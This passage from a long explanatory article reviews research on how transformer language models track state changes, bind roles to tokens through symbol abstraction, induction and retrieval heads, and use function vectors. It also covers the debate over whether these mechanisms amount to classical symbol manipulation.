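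$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

If each layer joins two neighbouring stretches of changes into one, every position covers 2 changes after one layer, 4 after two and 128 after seven. This is the same doubling scheme used to follow pointers, applied to changes.

The models' activations fit this scheme. The length of the opening part of the sequence that the model no longer needed grew exponentially from layer to layer, and so did the length of the sequences for which linear probes found the right order. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model worked through the changes one by one.

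Some models first used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders, and only three (A B C, B C A and C A B) take an even number. Parity is easy to compute because it only requires counting, and it rules out half of the answers. These models then narrowed down the rest with a version of the doubling scheme. They generally did worse on longer sequences than the models without the shortcut. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

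Li and colleagues point out that any model using these methods would show the signs they measured, but that these signs don't prove a model uses the methods. They also trained the models on this one task. The experiments with boxes suggest that ordinary language models don't combine changes in this way when they read a story. This may be because the stories name the objects in every operation, so gathering the relevant sentences is often enough.

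### What a fixed number of layers can't do

In theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track three objects through sequences of any length. It needs to count only the swaps, modulo 2, and the rotations, modulo 3, which simple circuits of constant depth can do. Li and colleagues explain that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Evaluating long logical formulas is another problem in this class.

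Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class defined by constant-depth circuits. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length in one pass.

This result concerns unlimited lengths. The doubling scheme handles a thousand changes in 10 rounds and a million in 20, which is well within the depth of a large model, so theory doesn't explain why a model loses track of a pill after one operation. The models trained by Li and colleagues also failed because they generalized poorly to longer sequences. They were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond it.

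### Writing down intermediate steps

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. If the model writes down an intermediate result, such as "*q* is 8", the new tokens are fed into the first layer, and the next prediction can use every layer again. The number of sequential steps the model can take then grows with the length of what it writes. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought.

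Sanford and colleagues showed that a single-layer transformer must write at least *k* tokens to follow *k* hops, unless it is very wide, and that a number of tokens proportional to *k* is enough. A model with six layers can follow 16 hops without writing any tokens. They leave open how layers and written tokens trade off in models that have several layers and also write.

A transformer can also handle overwritten values by writing out its steps. Brösamle proves that a transformer with latest-match attention and a chain of thought can simulate a word-RAM, a standard theoretical model of a computer with memory that programs can read and overwrite. The transformer writes out each change to a memory cell together with the cell's address. To read a cell, a head attends to the latest record with that address, so old values stay in the text but no longer have any effect. For a program that runs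 for $t$ steps on words of $w$ bits, the number of tokens needed is roughly proportional to $tw$. An earlier proof covers a less strict kind of attention, which picks the best match and breaks ties in favour of the latest.

Both proofs use hand-constructed weights. They show that text that can only be added to can serve in place of overwritable memory, but not that a trained model with ordinary attention uses text this way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests a more modest benefit for trained models. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal linking a removal to a particular box weakened as the number of operations grew. A model that writes down the boxes' contents along the way needs that signal only over a short stretch of text. It must write them down correctly, because later steps will read a wrong entry the same way as a right one.

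## Attention heads that work with abstract roles

The programs and stories so far name the things a model has to keep track of, such as *x*, Box 2 or Carla. A model may also need a variable that the text never names. Take these three lines, where the last item is missing:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The missing item is "ks", because each line ends by repeating its first item. This rule is ABA, where A and B are roles and the tokens that occupy them are fillers. The tokens "iac", "ptest" and "ks" all fill role A. Under the rule ABB, each line would end by repeating its second item.

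Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-70B on 2,000 prompts of this kind, built from randomly chosen tokens. The model completed 95 per cent of them correctly. It couldn't rely on familiar phrases, because the tokens were random. An ordinary induction head couldn't produce the answer either, because "Ixe" has no earlier occurrence for it to match, and matching the caret would make it copy an item from an earlier line.

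If a model represents roles separately from their fillers, its vectors for "iac" and "ptest" should share something when each token fills role A. The vector for "iac" should also change when "iac" fills role B instead.

### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head solve the task in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the last item of each complete line. At the second "iac", they match the first "iac". They copy where that token is in its line, but not which token it is. The result is a tag for role A. Under ABB, they would match the second item and write a tag for B.
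2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the final caret. They match places within a line, so they attend to the third items of the earlier lines and copy the role tags there. The result is a prediction that the next item has role A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, also work at the final caret. Their query contains role A, which matches the key at "ks". They copy the token and raise the logit of "ks".

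The last step is dereferencing, in which the model uses the role as a pointer to look up the token. This works only if the model has already bound "ks" to role A. Yang and colleagues assume that something like a binding ID links the two, but they don't test this assumption.

The idea for the first step came from a modified transformer, the Abstractor. According to *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023), ordinary attention mixes information about relations with information about the objects themselves, which makes relations slower to learn. The Abstractor therefore replaces a head's usual values with learned vectors $s_j$ that don't depend on the tokens:

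$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,s_j.$$

The tokens still determine the attention weights $A_{ij}$, but the output contains only the result of the comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbol abstraction heads learn to do roughly the same with ordinary value vectors, by reading position from the residual stream and ignoring token identity.

### Giving one token two roles

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs of prompts in which the same tokens have different roles:

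| | Original (ABA) | Counterfactual (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| First line | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac |
| Second line | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest |
| Third line | ks, ixe | ixe, ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same correct answer, and their complete lines end with the same tokens but in different roles. If a head's output at the end of a complete line contains only the token, copying that output from the counterfactual prompt into the original changes nothing. If it contains the role, the copy makes the original prompt appear to follow ABB, and the model should become more likely to answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The researchers patched head outputs at the ends of the complete lines to find symbol abstraction heads, and at the final caret to find symbolic induction heads.

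Testing retrieval heads requires a different pair of prompts. Both follow the ABA pattern, but the third line is "ks, ixe" in one and "ixe, ks" in the other. The predicted role is A in both, so patching a head's output at the final caret should change the answer only if that output contains the token itself.

Each head's score is the change in the difference between two logits:

$$s=(\ell'_{\text{ixe}}-\ell'_{\text{ks}})-(\ell_{\text{ixe}}-\ell_{\text{ks}}),$$

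where $\ell$ is a logit before the patch and $\ell'$ the same logit after it. If "ks" leads by 3 before the patch and by 1 afterwards, the score is 2, although the model still answers "ks". In Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest symbol abstraction heads scored about 0.5, and the strongest heads of the other two types about 1. One head therefore influences the answer but doesn't usually determine it.

The model has 5,120 heads, so some would score above zero by chance. Yang and colleagues shuffled the before and after values 5,000 times and set a threshold so that the probability of even one head exceeding it by chance was less than 5 per cent. Fairly few heads passed, and they appeared in the expected order of layers. These tests used 200 prompts for each type of head. The first version of the paper used only 20 and had no such threshold, so the later results are considerably more reliable.

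### What the heads match and copy

The attention patterns fit the three steps. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of a line to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the last items of the complete lines. Retrieval heads attended to the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and to the second under ABB.

To see what the heads' vectors contain, the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They ran the model on many prompts, measured how similar a head's vectors were for every pair of prompts, and compared the results with two predictions. If the vectors contain only the role, prompts with the same role should give similar vectors whatever the tokens are. If they contain only the token, the roles shouldn't matter. These are the correlations with each prediction, based on 40 sets of tokens:

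| Vectors | Role | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction heads, outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads, outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads, queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval heads, values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval heads, outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Retrieval heads start from a role and produce a token, as predicted. The keys of symbol abstraction heads were predicted to contain token identity, because the head has to recognise a repeated token, but they correlated more with the role (0.62) than with the token (0.22).

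Symbolic induction heads are less like ordinary induction heads than their name suggests. An exact counterpart would match on the previous role. Two roles aren't enough to test this, so Yang and colleagues used four-item rules such as AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position in its line (0.63 and 0.73) than with the previous role (0.33 and 0.29). Across all heads, the symbolic induction score was also almost uncorrelated with the standard induction-head score (0.11, or 0.13 in the paper's first version).

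Yang and colleagues caution that the roles aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of both symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads were somewhat more similar when two prompts shared tokens. But linear probes trained on one set of tokens distinguished A from B with over 98 per cent accuracy on prompts with entirely different tokens. The outputs therefore include a subspace that represents the role the same way whichever token fills it. This doesn't show that later heads read only that subspace, so the remaining token information could still influence the answer.

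The researchers then ablated heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, on 40 new prompts. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero for all three types. As controls, they instead removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer each time, or removed heads at random. In both controls, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect. The task clearly depends on the high-scoring heads, though they may do something more general than process roles.

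### The same steps with different heads

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. With ten examples in the prompt, the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models completed nearly all the patterns correctly and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few symbol abstraction heads under ABA and none under ABB, although some of their heads passed the tests for the other two types.

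The three types of head also appeared in analogy tasks, again in early, middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-70B. In one task, the model sees "[i j k] [i j l]", where the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet, and has to make the same change to "[w x y]". In another, it has to continue pairs of synonyms or antonyms. Copying isn't enough for the letter task, because the answer contains a "z" that may not appear in the prompt. The feed-forward layers mattered mainly after the retrieval heads had begun to act, which suggests that the model first fetches "y" from contextual memory and then uses parametric memory of the alphabet to convert it into "z".

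Different tasks often used different heads. If the model had one general set of symbol-processing heads, those that scored high on one task should also score high on others. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation between scores was 0.49 for ABA and ABB, 0.20 for these rules and the letter task, and 0.08 for the rules and word pairs. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation between scores on synonyms and antonyms was −0.63. Llama-3.1-70B may use one strategy for all these tasks, but it seems to carry out much of it with separate components for each.

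### A role or a task?

Symbolic induction heads closely overlap with the function-vector heads described in the second section. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found those heads by giving models examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and averaging each head's output at the end of the prompt. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer recognisable, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer form a set $\mathcal A$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs $\bar a_h^t$:

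$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal A}\bar a_h^t.$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, it raised the accuracy of GPT-J from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it seems to start a computation that later layers carry out. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program.

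Attention heads' scores for symbolic induction and for function vectors correlated at 0.86 in Llama-3.1-70B (0.82 in the first version of the paper). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector can be the output of a computation on abstract variables.

The results could also mean that the model represents the rule rather than the role of the next item. With only two rules, the next item has role A exactly when the task is to repeat the first item. Any two prompts that give the same token different roles also follow different rules, and a probe that distinguishes A from B distinguishes ABA from ABB equally well. The experiments therefore show that the model has a signal that is largely independent of the tokens and affects which item it repeats, but not whether this signal represents a variable or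 an instruction. Rules with more roles could separate the two, but the researchers used them only to study the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads.

A signal that ignores the particular tokens may still depend on how the prompt presents the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, across English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The heads whose outputs stayed most similar across formats were almost all different from the heads used to build the function vectors. In each of the four models tested, the top five heads in the two groups did not overlap.

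Opiełka and colleagues showed the difference with a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama-3.1-70B started to write the French word. A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Vectors from the format-independent heads mainly raised the probability of "sweet", whichever kind of prompt they came from, but by less than the English function vector did.

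This study used word relations rather than ABA patterns, so it doesn't directly contradict Yang and colleagues. However, it suggests that the heads that most influence a model's answers don't necessarily contain its most abstract representations.

### Training the mechanism from scratch

Researchers can't control the training data of a model like Llama, so some have trained small models on abstract patterns instead. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn to complete these patterns.

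In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb, one of Yang's co-authors, trained 12-layer transformers on five-token sequences to study which conditions produce the mechanism. The first three tokens follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a new example that the model has to complete.

Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. They attended from the third token to the earlier token it matched, and their outputs depended on the rule and hardly at all on the tokens. The models didn't develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the vector at the last position seemed to hold the two candidate answers in separate subspaces. Later layers then seemed to rotate them so that the right answer ended up where the output matrix could read it.

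The evidence for the rotation comes from how the vectors move through the layers and from a probe. Li and Webb trained the probe on ABA prompts to recognise whether the first of the two candidates was the right answer. On these prompts, the right answer is the token with role A. On ABB prompts, the token with role A is the wrong answer, but the probe still picked it in every case in layers 0 to 4. From layer 7, it picked the correct answer in every case. The models therefore go from representing the role to representing the answer, but Li and Webb didn't intervene on the rotation itself.

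### Flip rate and data diversity

Their main measure does involve an intervention. Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. Since the tokens were the same in both sets, the difference between the averages $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$ should contain only the role or rule. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the stream $z$ at that token in every layer $\ell$ at once:

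$$z_\ell\leftarrow z_\ell-\hat e_{A,\ell}+\hat e_{B,\ell}.$$

On ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy for most of their comparisons.

More varied training data led to higher flip rates. The rate was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary from 5 to 95 per cent. The number of training examples also affected the rate, but models trained on very few examples couldn't solve new prompts at all, so their low flip rates are less informative.

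Li and Webb also varied what they call role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. At 100 per cent, a token's identity determines its role. As the bias rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero, although the models still solved prompts in which tokens kept their usual roles. Models trained with full bias on a 100-token vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Models with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, presumably because comparing tokens is easier than memorising thousands of associations.

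These results support the claim that varied data encourages models to learn a signal that doesn't depend on particular tokens. The low flip rates are harder to interpret. Li and Webb attribute them to a solution based on simple token statistics, but don't explain how it would work. Without role-token bias, a token's identity gives no information about its role. Also, because the intervention changes only the third token, a model that compared all the tokens at the last position could follow the rule and still have a flip rate of zero.

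Besides diversity, the amount of training and the size of the model also affect the flip rate. With more training, the rate eventually rose sharply even for vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens. A tiny two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it learned the 50-token version, whereas the 12-layer model had 0 per cent at the same accuracy.

### A network without attention

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbolic computation. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when they used one matrix for queries, keys and values, and also when they used different feed-forward weights at each position. It was about 90 per cent when they replaced the dot product in attention with a small network.

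They then trained a feed-forward network without attention. It receives the embeddings of all the tokens as one long vector, which passes through four blocks. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. The rate fell with role-token bias, as it did for transformers. The network needed about twice as many training steps as the transformers to learn the task. A similar network also reached 100 per cent in a test of binding IDs with two names and two attributes.

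One reading is that attention isn't necessary for such mechanisms. That is plausible, because a feed-forward network can compare tokens and choose between them. To compare two numbers $u$ and $v$, it can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)$, which is zero only if they are equal. Doing this for every coordinate of two embeddings shows whether the tokens are the same. Suppose the result is a switch $r$, which is 1 for ABA and 0 for ABB. If $a$ and $b$ are corresponding coordinates of the two candidate answers and lie between 0 and some number $M$, then

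$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a-M(1-r)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-Mr)$$

gives $a$ for ABA and $b$ for ABB. With $a=3$, $b=5$ and $M=10$, the results are 3 and 5. Changing $r$ would flip the answer for any pair of tokens, which is what the intervention seems to do. Nobody has checked whether the trained network works this way, and Li and Webb describe its mechanism as an open question.

Earlier theory seemed to rule out part of this. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can learn a large family of relational tasks and apply them to symbols absent from training, and that classical fully connected networks fail to do so. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) objects that the proof of failure depends on an unusual way of presenting the input, and reports that fully connected networks do generalise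 on one of the supposedly impossible tasks under ordinary conditions. Li and Webb's result doesn't settle whether these networks can handle unseen symbols, because their prompts draw on a single vocabulary, so the network had probably seen every test token in other combinations.

The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that the flip rate doesn't identify one mechanism. The ordinary transformers reached rates near 100 per cent with abstraction heads and an apparent rotation, while the plain network reached 100 per cent with no heads. The test is also less specific in the plain network. In a transformer, the researchers change only the vector at the third token, so a flip shows where the model uses the information. The plain network has no separate vector for each token, so they add the difference to its entire hidden state in every block. A flip then shows that a signal independent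 of the tokens controls the choice, but not where that signal is or how the network computes it.

The two readings are compatible if the claim about attention is limited to this switch. The five tokens always occupy the same positions, so the network can learn fixed connections for comparing the third with the first and second. In ordinary text, a name can recur after three words or three hundred. An attention head can apply the same comparison at any distance, while a plain network of this kind would have to learn it separately for each pair of positions.

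## What the findings show about symbol manipulation

Whether a model that follows pointers and looks up variables is manipulating symbols depends on what counts as a symbol system. Cognitive scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, when neural networks became serious rivals to theories that describe thought as operations on language-like structures. The mechanisms found in transformers meet some of the classical requirements well and others poorly, and nobody seems to have tested them for at least one.

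### What counts as manipulating symbols

The best-known demand comes from a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates its argument. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and there seem to be no minds that understand only the first. This property is called systematicity. A classical symbolic system explains why it holds. The system represents the first sentence as a structure, $I(a,b,c)$, whose parts are the relation and the three people, so it can also build $I(b,c,a)$ from the same parts. Inference rules work on these parts too. A rule can replace $a$ with "someone" to get "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and it works the same way whoever $a$ is.

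A neural network might represent each sentence as a single pattern, without representing its parts separately. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, which a speaker could store as a list. This speaker would behave perfectly systematically. But a list could just as easily contain only three of the sentences, so it doesn't explain why every speaker of the language knows all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn demand an explanation of systematic behaviour, which good test scores don't provide.

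Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) is the usual reference for a second demand, operations over variables. A rule such as "repeat the first item" should work for any item, including one the system has never encountered in that position. The ABA patterns in the previous section belong to this tradition. Yang and colleagues note that researchers had already used such tasks to argue that people process symbols.

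A third requirement, associated with Gallistel and King, is an addressable memory that a system can both read and write. Attention meets the reading requirement fairly well, but a transformer can't overwrite earlier records.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) turns the first two demands into a checklist of 13 properties. Representations should have parts that a system can move, copy and compare as wholes, and roles that different fillers can occupy. Structures should also be able to nest inside one another. The system should be able to bind a filler to a role, extract it again, and branch depending on a representation's structure.

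### Binding by multiplying and by adding

To meet the first demand, a network needs a way to represent structure in numbers. Adding up word vectors isn't enough, because the sum doesn't depend on word order. If Ann is (1, 0) and Tim is (0, 1), their vectors add up to (1, 1) in both "Ann loves Tim" and "Tim loves Ann".

Paul Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation of 1990, gives each role a vector as well. It multiplies each role vector $r_i$ by the vector $f_i$ of its filler, and adds the products:

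$$T=\sum_i r_i^\top f_i.$$

Each product is a table of numbers. Suppose the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved is (0.8, −0.6). The two sentences then have different tables:

$$T_{\text{Ann loves Tim}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_{\text{Tim loves Ann}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the lover vector by the table gives the person who does the loving. The result is (1, 0), or Ann, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or Tim, for the second. The extraction is exact because the role vectors are perpendicular. If they are only independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, a related set of vectors still extracts every filler exactly.

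The drawback is that the table gets large. With 10 dimensions for roles and 500 for fillers, it has 5,000 entries. If a filler is itself such a table, as in a sentence within a sentence, each further level multiplies the size by 10.

If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each row of the table becomes a separate register for one role. The subspaces for names and numbers that Wu and colleagues found in their program-reading model look much like this case. Smolensky and colleagues count binding IDs as an example of the labels their theory predicts, although the model adds an ID to an item instead of multiplying the two. Adding everything into a single vector would lose the pairings, because the sum of Ann, ID 0, Bob and ID 1 is the same whichever person has which ID. Addition works in a transformer because each sum stays at its own position and attention can read the positions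 separately. At any one position, the item and its ID fill two different roles.

### How the mechanisms measure up

The table below compares five mechanisms from the previous sections against five abilities that the classical demands imply. "Nesting" means placing one structure inside another, as in "John loves the dog that Mary loves". "Untested" means that no study discussed in those sections tested the mechanism for that ability.

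| | Arbitrary fillers | Reuse of the same operation | Rebinding | Nesting | Beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Random tokens work, but a head trained on fixed triggers responds only to those | Yes, at every position | Doubtful; in a theoretical model, the old value often wins | Untested | Works on new random sequences, but only for tokens the head has learned to match |
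| Binding IDs | Yes, across names and countries | Yes, the same IDs serve different pairs and partly transfer between tasks | Researchers can swap IDs; after a swap in the text, models redirect the question | Untested | Hard to judge without knowing the training text; some artificial IDs work |
| Program dereferencing | New pairs of known names and numbers; new names untested | Partly; one head serves two steps of a chain | Untested, because each variable has one value | Untested; chains only | Chains of 13 steps after training on 4, but failures when the answer is in line 1 |
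| Role heads | Yes, with some trace of the token | Partly; other tasks often use other heads | Yes, each line gives a role a new token | Untested | Unclear in large models; some small models fail when tokens change roles |
| Feed-forward lookup | No, only stored items | The weights are shared, but each association needs its own entry | Only by training or editing | Untested | Edits carry over to paraphrases, but not to reversed facts |

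The evidence is strongest for arbitrary fillers. All these mechanisms except feed-forward lookup work with combinations that the model is unlikely to have memorised. Feed-forward lookup provides the weakest evidence because it is the transformer's equivalent of the list of four sentences. Recalling a stored fact is therefore poor evidence of symbol manipulation, but it isn't evidence against symbol manipulation in the transformer as a whole, since a classical computer also keeps lists of facts.

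The empty column is a bigger problem for the claim that transformers have a full symbol system. Following *j* to *k* to 2 takes several steps, but nothing in such a chain is nested inside anything else. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews behavioural tests of nesting. On synthetic benchmarks, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, but they fail almost completely when they have to build unfamiliar structures, such as a longer series of nested prepositional phrases. Researchers later attributed part of this failure to accidental features of how one benchmark writes out meanings. Transformers improved significantly once the researchers rewrote the training data without changing its meaning. The behavioural evidence is therefore mixed, and it doesn't show which mechanism a successful model uses.

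### What a transformer can be built to do

Unlike most of the research in the previous sections, Smolensky and colleagues wrote a symbolic program and translated it into the weights of a transformer, so they knew what every connection does.

The main example is a task called Swap. The prompt contains one example, in which "B C V D E" turns into "D E V B C", and then "F G V J K L", which the model has to transform in the same way. The correct answer is "J K L V F G". V stays in the middle because it is part of the template, which turns "*x* V *y*" into "*y* V *x*". The other letters fill the slots *x* and *y*, each of which can hold any number of letters.

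An induction head can do part of this. Once the model has written J, the head finds the earlier J and copies the K after it. But L ends the second slot, *y*, so there is no letter left in that slot to copy. The model has to identify L as part of slot *y*, find that V followed slot *y* in the example's answer, and write V. This requires matching on the slot, which is a role, instead of on the letter.

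The constructed transformer does this with 29 rules, each of which has a condition and an action. Every layer carries out one rule with a single attention head. The query and the key test the condition, and the value vector carries out the action. The residual stream at each position consists of separate subspaces for variables such as the letter, its position and its slot. There are no feed-forward layers, because the task only requires copying letters. Swap involves 11 of the 13 properties on the checklist. The other two are nesting and composing several templates. Preliminary work on these used prompts that define two operations, *swap* and *twice*, and then ask for

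$$\text{swap}(\text{twice}(ab),\ \text{swap}(c,d)).$$

The network writes out the inner results, *abab* and *dc*, before combining them into *dcabab*.

This shows that attention, keys and values are suitable parts for a symbol processor. But the constructed network differs from ordinary transformers in several ways that remove their main weaknesses. Its heads attend to exactly one position or to none. After each layer, every variable returns to a single value, so a new value replaces the old one. Groups of layers can repeat until nothing changes. The network also passes the complete residual stream from one generated letter to the next, whereas an ordinary transformer passes on only the chosen token. Smolensky and colleagues also made the task easier by not allowing any letter to occur twice within a question or an answer.

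They also prove that networks of this type can compute anything a computer can, by translating each instruction of a Turing machine (a standard theoretical model of a computer) into five rules. The proof needs heads that can look forward in the text and rules that can rewrite any position, and an ordinary left-to-right language model has neither. Computing power doesn't settle the dispute anyway. Van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* that symbolic systems and neural networks can both compute anything computable, so they differ in what each does easily.

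### What training produces

Smolensky and colleagues stress that their construction concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn. They also trained several ordinary models from scratch on about 280,000 template prompts, with up to four slots and up to four symbols per slot. The symbols were pairs of lower-case letters. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

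| Model | New prompts of the same kind | Upper-case symbols | Seven symbols per slot | Seven slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 85.7 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 18.3 |
| Small GPT-type model | 99.97 | 0.7 | 69.1 | 22.5 |
| Small GPT-type model, attention only | 99.9 | 0.7 | 71.2 | 33.5 |
| Mamba | 91.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

During training, the models saw upper-case symbols only in prompts to repeat a single symbol. This gave them a chance to learn embeddings for these symbols, but they could almost never use the symbols in a template. By Marcus's standard this is a clear failure, because the models learned a rule that works for some symbols rather than for any symbol. They did much better with longer slots, so they hadn't just memorized a list of prompts.

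Llama-3.1-70B can nevertheless complete ABA patterns made of random tokens, probably because of its training data. Nearly every token appears in a great variety of contexts in a large language model's training data, while the upper-case symbols appeared in only one context in the data for these small models. Li and Webb's experiments with role-token bias also support this explanation. "Arbitrary fillers" in a trained transformer therefore seems to mean any token that appeared in sufficiently varied contexts during training, whereas a classical program accepts a new symbol the first time it appears.

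Large models also had trouble with the templates. In autumn 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave a dozen language models 100 prompts, each with a single example. GPT-4 did best, with 75 per cent correct, while Llama-3.1-70B got 12 per cent. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But Llama-3.1-70B completed nearly all the ABA and ABB patterns, despite its low score on the templates. The two tests differ in format and in the number of examples, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Still, it suggests that a mechanism for roles filled by single tokens, such as the role heads, doesn't automatically extend to roles filled by strings.

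### Symbols as a product of learning

Yang and colleagues draw the boldest conclusion from such mechanisms. They think their results may resolve the old dispute by showing that each side was partly right. Symbol processing doesn't have to be built in if a network develops it through training, contrary to what Marcus and others have argued. But if the network has to develop it to reason abstractly, then those who said that abstract thought requires symbols were right.

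The second half is harder to support than the first. Disabling the role heads ruins Llama's performance on the patterns, so this model depends on them. Another network might solve the same task without anything comparable. Li and Webb's network, which has no attention, shows at least that very different designs can learn such patterns.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer's architecture already provides some of the operations needed for symbol manipulation, so the model only has to learn to use them during training. Attention compares vectors for similarity, which lets a head detect that two items are the same. It also separates what a head matches from what it copies, which is a form of indirection.

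One can also accept the mechanisms but deny that they amount to symbols, since they are only approximately abstract. The role vectors keep traces of particular tokens, which Yang and colleagues suggest might explain content effects, where a model reasons better about some subjects than others even though the logic is the same. These traces make a model less like a classical computer, but not less like a human mind, since people show content effects too.

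According to Millière and Buckner, circuits in neural networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, and some are better described as a collection of rules of thumb. They think an approximate match is still useful if it predicts how the model responds to new inputs and interventions. The pointer formula for lists of 20 groups is an example. An exact pointer to a place in the list was the right starting point, but it predicted the model's choices poorly until the researchers added details that no classical account would have suggested.

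Other researchers prefer to combine the two kinds of system from the start. In their model of the brain, van Gils and colleagues connect a network for graded, overlapping meanings to a subsystem that handles discrete symbols one after another. One of their reasons is that a network can easily confuse the two stars in a sentence like "the little star is to the left of the big star", because the stars share most of their features. Their evidence comes from human cognition, not transformers. Smolensky and colleagues propose a similar design for language models, in which one part of the residual stream would hold discrete variables that only certain heads can write to, and ordinary components would decide when to use them. Trained transformers have no such fixed division, though the letter analogies in the previous section suggest a loose version of it.

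### Only an implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either fails to be systematic or succeeds because it implements a classical symbol system, a choice Millière and Buckner describe as a dilemma. In the second case, the network only shows how the symbols are realised. On this view, binding IDs and dereferencing heads don't challenge symbolic theory, because they implement symbols just as transistors do in a computer.

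If transformers merely implemented a classical system, the symbolic description should account for what they do, apart from random slips, but in several of the earlier cases it doesn't. Nothing in a classical memory would make it confuse the tenth clause with the eleventh more often than with the second, mix up two bindings because their labels are similar, or leave a pill out of Box 3 because somebody removed a pill from Box 0. The vector description explains these errors, because it includes the facts that the labels are points in a continuous space and that removal leaves a tag at the object.

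Classicists can reply that every real system makes mistakes. People also lose track of long lists, and nobody concludes that they lack the underlying rules. Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, what a system can do in principle, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. The classicists' reply is plausible for blurred positions, which behave like an exact pointer with limited precision. It is less plausible for the pill, where the model applies a different rule rather than applying the right one imprecisely.

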